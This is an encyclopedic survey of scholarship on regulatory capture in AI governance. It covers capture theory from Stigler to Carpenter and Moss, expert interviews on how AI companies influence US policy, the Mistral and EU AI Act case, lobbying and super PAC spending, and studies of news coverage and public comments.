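# Academic studies of regulatory capture in AI governance

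## What regulatory capture means and why scholars expect it in AI

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because of industry influence on policymakers. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying American railways, trucking, airlines and broadcasting. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, it became a common explanation for failures of oversight. Governments have since begun to write rules for artificial intelligence, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and scholars now ask whether AI companies could skew those rules in their favor, or already have.

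Regulatory capture requires that industry influence cause harm to the public. Industry influence covers any effect that companies have on policy, and much of it is harmless or useful. For example, a company might show a regulator that a proposed safety test misses the fault it should detect, and the regulator might then write a better test that benefits the public. Harmful rules can also have other causes, such as legislators' mistakes or a lack of agency funding, and these cases are not capture.

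### From Stigler's theory to a standard of proof

People suspected regulatory capture long before scholars had a theory of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission supervising the railroads under the act satisfied a popular demand, that its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that industry captured even the earliest national regulators. But Carpenter and Moss (2014) observe in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter records only one interested person's prediction. It does not show whether the commission came to share the railroads' view.

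The economist George Stigler set out the theory in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", and his cases included state weight limits for trucks and occupational licensing. The benefits of such regulation are concentrated and the costs are diffuse, so a few firms with a great deal at stake will organise, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not. Readers have treated the article as the founding text on regulatory capture, though it never uses that phrase, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler later recommended testing the theory by working out who gains and who loses from a policy and deducing its real purpose from those effects. Every policy makes somebody better off, so a search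 for winners is bound to succeed, and the economist Roger Noll warned that the method risks tautology.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the economic literature, distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the term. In the broad sense, capture occurs whenever special interests affect state intervention of any kind, and in the narrow sense, when regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that should control them. In the review's central model of how influence might work, a legislature oversees an agency that regulates a firm. The agency can learn the firm's true costs but the legislature can't, so the firm will pay the agency to keep quiet, up to the profit it would lose if the legislature found out. Other models involve revolving doors (staff moving between government and the companies it regulates), lobbying with information, and threats. Much later confusion begins with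 the broad sense, because it doesn't require harm. Under that definition, any company that influences AI policy has captured it.

Carpenter and Moss tightened the concept. In their definition, capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". From this they derive three things that anyone who alleges capture ought to show:

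1. **An account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong.** The scholar has to say what policy would serve the public, and defend it, so that others can dispute it. Some would take what democratic majorities repeatedly vote for, others a calculation of costs and benefits. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That yardstick is handy for an old agency with a clear mandate and much less so for AI, where legislatures have often not yet decided what they want.
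2. **A shift of policy away from that account and towards the industry's interest.** This needs a baseline, either an earlier policy or a credible picture of the policy that would otherwise have emerged.
3. **Industry action that aimed at the shift and helped to cause it.** The action must have been effective enough to explain an appreciable part of the change.

Showing that an industry benefited from a rule, or had a motive to seek it, can't replace the third step. Carpenter and Moss use the example of a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a son quarrel with his father days before the father's death. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but it is hardly grounds for a conviction. Their examples from the scholarship show how often researchers have treated this kind of suspicion as proof. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped pressing for changes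 to a federal standard on cotton dust after paying to meet it, and inferred that they now valued the standard as an obstacle to newcomers. They may have, but inertia, broad public support for the standard or the difficulty of changing a federal rule could also explain their silence. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), his chapter in the volume, Carpenter calls the evidentiary standards of this literature "rather low".

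Carpenter's own standard for showing capture is very high. Carpenter and Moss say the American case that comes closest to meeting it is airline regulation by the Civil Aeronautics Board, but even there they find industry intent and action hard to prove. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, objects that the definition is exceptionally demanding and that perhaps no case satisfies it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss concede that their test may miss real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. The requirement of intent excludes the most cases. If officials absorb an industry's outlook through years of friendly contact that nobody in the industry planned, the public may still suffer from industry influence, but Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture. It is reasonable to define capture as industry influence that harms the public, and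 to use the three steps as the standard for demonstrating it convincingly.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to abolish the rules or replace them entirely. Stigler and his followers tended to assume the strong kind, which made deregulation the natural remedy. The case studies in the 2014 volume mostly found limited capture, and in their conclusion Moss and Carpenter describe it as neither absolute nor one-dimensional. So an argument for repealing a rule has to show that the public would be better off without it, not just that companies have distorted it. People who allege capture often leave out this comparison.

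### Barriers and corrosion

Stigler's generation worried about barriers to entry, meaning rules that protect incumbents, companies already established in a market, from new competitors. An incumbent may welcome such a rule if complying costs it less than the competition would. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year in testing, documentation and staff. That is 1% of the budget of a company with $1 billion, but half the budget of a start-up with $20 million, and the start-up closes. The incumbent ends up $20 million a year ahead if the start-up would have taken $30 million of its annual profits, but $6 million behind if the start-up would have taken only $4 million, in which case it would prefer no rule.

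The effect depends on the cost being fixed. If compliance cost 1% of each developer's budget, the start-up would pay $200,000 and stay in business. The arithmetic alone doesn't establish capture, because the rule might prevent accidents that would harm the public far more than the loss of one competitor. A rule can also create a barrier that nobody intended. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that if the threshold doesn't change, a rule that covers only today's most advanced models will cover much more ordinary ones in a few years, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. Large companies would benefit from such a rule even if they had opposed it.

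In corrosive capture, by contrast, industry influence makes regulation weaker than the public interest calls for. A statute may be weakened in drafting, an agency may stop enforcing it, or officials may keep a stricter authority from stepping in. Carpenter and Moss cite two federal banking agencies whose rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders. They think most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades are corrosive, partly because companies find it easier to agree on weaker rules. A barrier splits an industry because it helps some firms and hurts others, whereas lighter rules can save money for every firm. They also caution that deregulation that voters have endorsed in repeated elections is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency carries out on its own. This caution is relevant to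 AI policy after a change of government.

The remedy also depends on the direction of capture. Repealing a rule may help if incumbents have turned it into a barrier to entry, but if they have weakened the rule, repeal would remove what is left of it.

### Why AI looks prone to capture

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which the article describes as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes three reasons for this from Metcalf, all plausible but less simple than they look: innovation is fast, the companies know far more than the regulators, and the money and talent are concentrated in a few firms.

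Rapid changes in AI make regulators dependent on the people who develop it, because an agency writing rules for a technology that changed last month will turn to them for information. Dickinson adds that legislators who act early must write answers into law before the questions are settled. But rapid change also makes rules less effective at keeping out competitors, since a company that secures a rule suited to its present products may find a year later that competitors build theirs differently. Ball notes that thresholds drafted before "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training, would not have covered those models at all.

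The information gap is probably the strongest of the three, because it closely matches the mechanism in Dal Bó's central model. Regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that understand the product better, and Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, thinks this happens without corruption, through ordinary contact. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues for example that companies that help define legal categories such as "developer" and "user" can shift the cost of compliance onto others. The gap isn't inevitable, however. Ball reports that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies set up to test advanced models, have hired able experts despite the limits on public pay.

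Concentration in the AI industry gives a few companies the means to lobby and enough at stake to make it worthwhile, but it also makes them easier to watch. Ball argues that the law can deal with frontier developers (those building the most capable systems) without a huge increase in government capacity, partly because there are few of them.

All three conditions make influence likely, but they don't establish whether it harms anyone or in which direction it would push. Scholars disagree about the direction.

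### Do safety rules protect big companies, or do safety claims protect them from rules?

The argument about barriers rests largely on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that favored American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they closed the legal shops. The two groups didn't have to conspire. The R Street Institute applies this theory to AI, with AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. The advocates may be sincere, but their warnings both persuade legislators that strict rules are necessary and give moral cover to incumbents who want to raise their rivals' costs. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes a more open version of the alliance in regulatory "sandboxes",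 where companies, officials and advisers try out new systems together. Metcalf has a similar concern about safety rules, but also examines remedies other than abandoning regulation.

R Street describes a market in which the technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. It argues that incumbents under such pressure will seek protection from the state. That motive is plausible, but in a market this open, barriers to entry, if any exist, have not worked so far. R Street names no AI rule that an incumbent obtained and that then kept a rival out. It also mentions that companies may get involved early to head off harsher regulation, but that motive would lead them to seek softer rules. So far, R Street has evidence only of motive. Its conclusion that private governance may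 be preferable to public rules also needs the comparison with no regulation that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

Ball doubts the premise, writing that the technology industry "has been remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition ...". His support is thin. A footnote says that large firms have preferred to exploit existing law, and gives Amazon's skill in steering around antitrust rules as the example. Some AI companies have publicly called for regulation, but this is weak evidence that they want barriers to competition. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for oversight of the most powerful AI tools, and that Microsoft published a five-point plan for regulating AI. Oversight limited to the most powerful systems would fall first on OpenAI itself, and a company may endorse rules in general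 while opposing each actual bill. Ball's claim is best taken as a reason to demand evidence of lobbying for a particular barrier, which his opponents have not supplied.

Ball also worries about a different set of bootleggers. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and a central regulator would give them a single place to lobby for restrictions, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output in their field. If they succeeded at the public's expense, that would be capture that harmed AI companies.

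In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue nearly the opposite of R Street, saying that companies use the language and tools of safety to fend off binding rules. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how programmers used code to reduce the burden of the law. Some techniques help a company avoid existing law. For example, a company can argue that privacy law does not cover synthetic data, which is computer-generated training material, because it describes no real person. Other techniques help a company shape future law, and these are closer to capture.

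Yew and Judge's main example is evaluations, which test what an AI model can do and how dangerous it might be. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous when they present their own safety policies, which promise stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. In policy debates, they describe the same science as immature. When California considered SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the "nascency" of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help such testing to mature. Yew and Judge see a loop in which claims of rigour make voluntary commitments look sufficient, and claims of immaturity justify more research and further delay in legislating.

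A test good enough to decide whether a model is safe to release seems good enough to put in a statute. A defender could reply that companies can revise an internal test in a week, while legislatures can't revise a statute that quickly. If the science is immature, advice to wait may be sound, and a legislator who takes it has not necessarily been captured. The quoted statements are evidence of what companies asked for, but they don't show that policy changed as a result.

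Another of Yew and Judge's examples comes closer to showing capture. In its comments on an early draft of the EU's AI Act, Google asked lawmakers to make clear that open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify, was out of scope. The final Act exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk systems and some other categories. The outcome resembles the request, but the example lacks evidence that Google's request had much to do with the exemption, which independent programmers and researchers had their own reasons to want. It also lacks an argument that the public is worse off. Yew and Judge explicitly do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people, only that a protective purpose can hide a second function.

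Weak rules can also have causes other than capture. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes an aggressive campaign to portray AI regulation as needless friction, and a complete reversal of the US federal position, which looks like corrosive capture. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require companies to be involved. It argues that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that dismantling safety oversight will bring national security, because they fear a rival power will dominate AI. If officials reached that belief on their own, the result may be bad policy but not capture. The case for capture is stronger if companies deliberately spread the belief to escape regulation and succeeded. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about who persuaded whom, which published policy positions rarely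 contain.

One rule can do both of the kinds of damage that the two theses describe. Suppose a legislature drops a strict liability law and instead makes every developer adopt the kind of safety framework that the largest companies already run. The public gets weaker protection than the liability law would have given, the incumbents pay almost nothing extra, and a start-up has to build a compliance department. Still, the theses predict different behaviour. Companies that want barriers to entry should support costly mandatory rules and oppose exemptions for small firms, while companies that want weaker regulation should favour voluntary standards and fight binding ones, even if those would also burden their rivals. In interviews, experts on US AI policy have mostly feared the corrosive kind of capture.

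## What 17 interviews with policy experts found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with experts about how AI companies influence US policy and what a captured policy would look like. The four researchers, based at Harvard and the research institute RAND, defined capture as requiring both harm to the public and industry influence. They chose interviews because most information about influence never becomes public.

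Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in the EU or Britain. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many uses, such as large language models. This kept companies from influencing how they were portrayed, but it also meant they could not dispute the motives that others attributed to them.

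Wei first asked what AI regulation should achieve, who from industry takes part, and what those companies want. He then showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy, and asked whether any were missing, which mattered most in AI, and what examples the interviewee had seen.

### Fifteen mechanisms of influence

The table below sets out the 15 mechanisms in their five groups, with the number of interviews in which experts called each one important.

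| Group | Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy | Lobby, meet or testify before policymakers | 13 |
| | Procedural obstruction | Stall a process, for example with repeated lawsuits | 1 |
| Incentive shaping | Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns or give officials personal benefits | 4 |
| | Private threats | Threaten officials with lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |
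| | Revolving door | Hire officials, or supply staff to government | 3–6 |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| | Information management | Withhold, select or distort information | 9 |
| | Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Cultural capture | Group identity | Appeal to officials as members of the same group | 3–6 |
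| | Relationship networks | Use personal ties to officials | 3–6 |
| | Status | Benefit from prestige as experts or celebrities | 7 |
| Indirect capture | Academic capture | Influence researchers and think tanks, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| | Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| | Private regulator capture | Influence auditors or standards organisations | 3–6 |
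| | Public relations | Campaign to change public opinion | 3–6 |

These numbers measure opinion among a small group the researchers picked through expert lists, web searches and personal referrals. They don't measure how often companies use a mechanism or how well it works. Showing people a list also prompts them to mention what is on it, and Wei revised its examples as the interviews went on, so later interviewees saw a somewhat different version. Agenda-setting also has an advantage because it is very broad. It covers slogans, technical metrics and companies' own safety policies, so nearly anyone who follows AI policy could name a case.

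The zero for private threats is weak evidence that companies make none, because only the people involved would know about one, and just two of the interviews were with people who had worked in Congress. Some categories also overlap, so a company dinner for legislators could count as advocacy, a gift or relationship-building. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, and the other two settled disagreements. The team describes agreement as very high but gives no reliability figure, so outsiders can't judge how much the totals depend on the coders' choices. The gap between 15 and 13 is too small to interpret, but the gap between 15 and 1 probably reflects a real difference in what these experts worried about.

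The researchers also searched four databases for publications that mentioned both AI policy and some form of capture. They found 255 and kept 120. Most of these discussed capture in a few sentences to a paragraph, usually as a warning attached to another proposal. Information capture appeared in 57 of the 120, incentive shaping in 12 and status in one. Experts raised status in seven of the 17 interviews, so people close to policymaking may see a form of influence that scholars have hardly studied.

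### How companies influence what policymakers hear

One think-tank expert told Wei that "the battle is being fought on the front of agenda-setting". A common argument is that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI in order to win an arms race with China. A policymaker who accepts this will see every new rule as help for a rival, and may never consider how much harm the rule would prevent. Abiri's account of deregulation left open whether officials reached this belief on their own. Wei and colleagues, citing one interview and a news article, report that companies regularly press the argument on officials. This is evidence that companies spread the argument, but officials might have believed it anyway.

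Voluntary commitments can also set the agenda, though less visibly. The interviewees cited Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the promises several companies made to the White House in 2023. A legislator who wants a bill quickly can start from a finished document with definitions and procedures that companies already follow. The debate then turns to whether to make those procedures binding, and other protections may never reach the draft. The researchers caution that self-regulation can be beneficial. A template does harm only if it displaces something better, and none of the examples includes a comparison with what might have been adopted instead.

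Other interviewees described how companies choose what gets discussed. An AI ethics researcher said that the focus on generated text and images lets policing, military and surveillance uses go ignored. The same researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images as the main measure of ethical AI, when it is only a small part of the problem. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and likened this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Civil society groups without engineers then drop out. But some of those details determine whether a rule works, so a technical discussion is not in itself a sign of capture.

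Information management came up in nine interviews. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies have been secretive about their training data. Some companies said they had no information about working conditions at their data suppliers. Companies also volunteer examples of responsible use, which can make regulation look unnecessary. Firms have commercial reasons for secrecy, so withholding information need not be a political tactic. The effect on a regulator is the same either way. In Dal Bó's model, a firm likewise gains because the legislature can't see what the firm knows.

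Status makes policymakers trust some speakers more than others. One researcher said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and outdated, and contrast them with "builders", who supposedly aren't afraid of AI because they understand how it works. Skill at building a system is poor evidence of understanding its effects on labour markets or elections, but a legislator may not separate the two. Another interviewee thought that politicians simply like to be near "the cool tech CEO". The former staffer described a cryptocurrency hearing where a company's witnesses, who were former senior officials, mixed useful expertise with points that suited their employer, so a policymaker who ignored them would have lost the expertise too.

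Advocacy leaves more of a public record. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry organisations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and report that industry accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year. Trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. Large members may control what an association says, so policymakers can mistake the view of a few big firms for a consensus. The researchers also note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, so their public statements are a poor guide to what they ask for.

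### Industry money in research

Academic capture came up in ten of the 17 interviews. Companies fund laboratories and research centres, and academics who study large models often need computing power that only companies can provide. One think-tank leader said this favours research useful to whoever owns the computers. Companies can also shift the debate without changing anybody's mind. Suppose ten scholars split evenly over a proposed rule, and companies give professorships, teaching relief and advisory posts to the five who oppose it. All ten remain honest, but the opponents now publish more and policymakers hear from them more often.

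The AI ethics researcher described standing among critics of corporate influence at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and asking how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A large share had. This shows how common industry ties are, though it is one person's recollection of a small circle, and the ties had evidently not stopped these people from criticizing industry. In academic capture, companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers. Nearly all of the interviewees' examples concern the first step. They make it plausible that industry money changes which questions academics study, but they don't trace any change in policy to that money.

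### Which outcomes the experts feared

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would leave AI rules too weak or prevent them altogether. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and laws that move duties from a model's developers to the businesses that deploy it. Some also worried about how rules would be enforced, though no country in the study was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Grantmakers at a foundation recalled that because regulators didn't understand the technology, they had let Facebook break old rules for as long as ten years, including those against racial targeting of housing advertisements.

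Only three interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition. An economist at a US think tank said that worries about rules that keep out newcomers are irrelevant when training a single model costs a billion dollars. For example, a compliance cost of $10 million would add only 1% to a $1 billion training bill, and a newcomer without the billion is shut out whatever the law requires. This argument holds for companies that want to build the most capable models, but not for a small firm that adapts an existing model or trains a specialised one, if the same rule covers that firm.

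Another think-tank expert's reason was that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully and so weren't trying to protect a market. That no longer holds, since Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts US revenue from AI at about $41 billion in 2025 and the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Incumbents now have a market to protect, so the worry about barriers is more relevant than it was to the people Wei interviewed. The former staffer had described one way such barriers arise, in which large companies get their existing practices written into law and so force competitors to match them.

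Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many were concerned about the level of industry influence. Wei and colleagues likewise warn against declaring capture while the rules are still being debated. Capture is hard to judge partly because experts have different views of the public interest. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal did in more than seven. Two experts could therefore agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether the result was capture. The study also leaves out interest groups other than industry and the ways in which industry influence might benefit the public, so it can't show whether companies do more harm than good overall.

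### Cédric O, Mistral and the AI Act

The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one as soon as governments passed rules, because the officials who wrote the rules would be valuable to the companies that had to follow them. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Two others independently cited the case of the former French minister Cédric O and the AI company Mistral.

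O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, recalled that he said "we need more regulation" while in office. He then joined Mistral, and later testified under oath at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that he had co-founded the company. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. PYMNTS reported that a French senator, Catherine Morin-Desailly, nonetheless accused O and Mistral of having influenced the government's position to weaken the Act.

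In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models that underlie general-purpose AI, but they got only part of what they wanted. The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most providers must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which is useful to Mistral because it has released many of its models openly.

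Whether these rules are weak depends on what they are compared with. Corporate Europe Observatory and two allied groups concluded that one-sided lobbying had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted from the rules". The final text is weaker than the European Parliament's position of June 2023, which put duties to assess and reduce risks on all such models, but stricter than the European Commission's original draft of 2021, which had no specific rules for general-purpose AI.

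The first part of the definition, an outcome against the public interest, remains open because nobody has shown that the duties dropped from the Parliament's version would have protected the public at an acceptable cost. On the second part, there is strong evidence that Mistral tried to influence the law, and O's contacts gave it an unusual opportunity. But the French government had its own reasons for wanting a national AI industry and might have taken the same position without him. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. Anyone who supported lighter rules to help Europe compete with American companies would have wanted to know about those talks. The case shows industry influence through the revolving door, with partial success at most, but doesn't establish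 capture.

### Lobbying and election spending since the interviews

Lobbying has grown quickly since 2024. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026), a review of federal disclosures, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older technology companies still spend heavily. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. The growth fits the interviewees' emphasis on advocacy, but the totals don't show what each company asked for, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

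Election spending has become much more important since the interviews. Donations came up as an important mechanism of capture in only four of the 17 interviews, and one more expert expected them to become important. One interviewee noted that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of that year's midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

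Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, with money from two opposed networks. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, but Anthropic's support is also an attempt at industry influence.

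The two networks clashed most heavily in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, who lost in November. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

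Election results may be the wrong measure of the super PACs' influence, though. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal filings shortly before the vote and found that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it could hardly change who won but might earn a future legislator's goodwill. The advertisements often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined one that praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another that praised a Republican "MAGA warrior". A legislator who watched millions of dollars go into defeating Bores might also decide against sponsoring an AI bill. That influence would be hard to detect because the bill would never be introduced.

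Leading the Future also wants one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. In early 2024, no interviewee thought that companies were seeking capture through governance structures, such as the division of power between federal and state authorities. Yet Wei and colleagues had listed poor federal policies that displace state ones as a possible form of capture, and Carpenter and Moss's example of federal banking agencies blocking state mortgage laws fits this description. If Congress overrode strong state laws with a weak national one after heavy industry pressure, researchers would have good reason to investigate it as corrosive capture. A national law at least as protective as the state laws it replaced would be much harder to call corrosive capture, even if the same companies had lobbied for it.

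## What news reports, public comments and standards committees show

Interviews show what well-informed people believe about industry influence. Researchers have since looked for evidence of that influence in documents. One team coded news reports, another analysed the comments that companies and others send to US agencies, and several researchers have tried to find out who writes the technical standards for the EU's AI Act.

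### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms by which AI companies might capture regulation, then looked for them in 100 news articles. They based the list on ten months of weekly meetings where seven experts discussed the news, and on earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
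|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Revolving door, officials' stakes in companies |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards in closed consortia, recruiting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding laws, moving to countries with weaker rules |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Hyping technology, funding research, playing down harms |

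The team drew 25 of the articles at random from its own collection of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between 2023 and 2025. Two researchers read each article and marked every mechanism they saw.

The researchers recorded 249 instances, 79 in the first set and 170 in the second. Attempts to shape knowledge and public debate were the most frequent, followed by elusion of law, which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws. The most common justification for the conduct, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15%.

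By the team's count, 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one mechanism of capture. The number is high largely because the categories are broad. Exaggerating what a product can do counts as capture, whether or not any official believes the claim. So does training a model on books without permission. A company that does this may be breaking copyright law, but it has not changed the law, and if a court penalises it, the law has worked. A government's adoption of the industry's framing also counts, though officials may have reached the same view on their own. An article can therefore be counted without reporting any change of policy, let alone a harmful one.

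The totals also depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set (ten of 25 articles) and 3% of the second (two of 75). Neither figure measures how much lobbying takes place. The first set came from people collecting examples of capture. The second consisted of Reuters reports from around a summit, which mostly cover public events, while lobbying usually happens in private. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees called advocacy important, so its near-absence from the Reuters articles probably reflects the limits of news coverage. The team also selected Reuters articles partly by headline words, including "antitrust", "regulat" and the names of large companies, which may have brought in more legal disputes.

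Before discussion, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. Exact matches are hard to reach when coders can choose several mechanisms from a list of 27, but having none in common for about a third of the articles suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

Birhane and colleagues had their coders reach agreement through discussion. They argue that discussion reveals simple mistakes, such as overlooked evidence, as well as misunderstood definitions and different readings of the same passage. In one case, a coder marked a partnership between Mistral and the German defence company Helsing as economic coercion of the government. The team then clarified that coercion requires an explicit threat, and dropped the label. It also excluded labels on which the two readers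 could not agree. This procedure probably improved the final labels, but it doesn't show that a different team would arrive at similar ones, especially as the coders belonged to the group that devised the scheme.

The paper states that it does not try to quantify how much capture occurs and that its results do not establish causal effects on regulation. Yet it concludes that the AI industry's power is so corrosive that policymakers "ought to treat it as an emergency". Urgent action before there is proof could be reasonable if the possible harm is great enough, but the case for it would need evidence other than these counts. The study is more useful as a source of cases to investigate. It identified ten instances of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, officials held a stake in a company while in public office. A researcher could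 examine what the official decided in each case and who gained.

### Public comments and information capture

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them. In principle this gives a small charity the same access as a large company. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wagner (2010) explained how this process can instead make access unequal. Wagner defined information capture as the excessive use of information, and of the burden of processing it, to gain control over regulatory decisions.

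The process starts because nothing limits what participants may file. Every technical submission takes the agency and other participants time to read, and groups with little money or expertise fall behind and drop out. That leaves the agency with a lopsided record and with threats of lawsuits that come mostly from industry. A company can win this way by wearing its opponents down, without persuading anyone. Wagner thinks this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and no company is trying to manipulate the process. Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof requires intent, so it would exclude the unintended cases.

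Wagner's evidence came from a preliminary study, written with two co-authors, of US rules on hazardous air pollutants. It found that industry had sent more than 76% of the comments. Public interest representatives, a group that included state and local regulators, averaged 5%. Between the proposed and final versions, the agency made an average of more than ten changes that weakened each rule and two that strengthened it. Wagner presumes that the agency made the weakening changes in response to industry's demands, which is plausible, although some may have corrected errors in the proposals.

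*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of information capture in AI policy. It uses 2,664 comments from 40 federal dockets, the files that agencies open for proposed rules or requests for information. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited. In a check against 101 hand-marked documents, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format.

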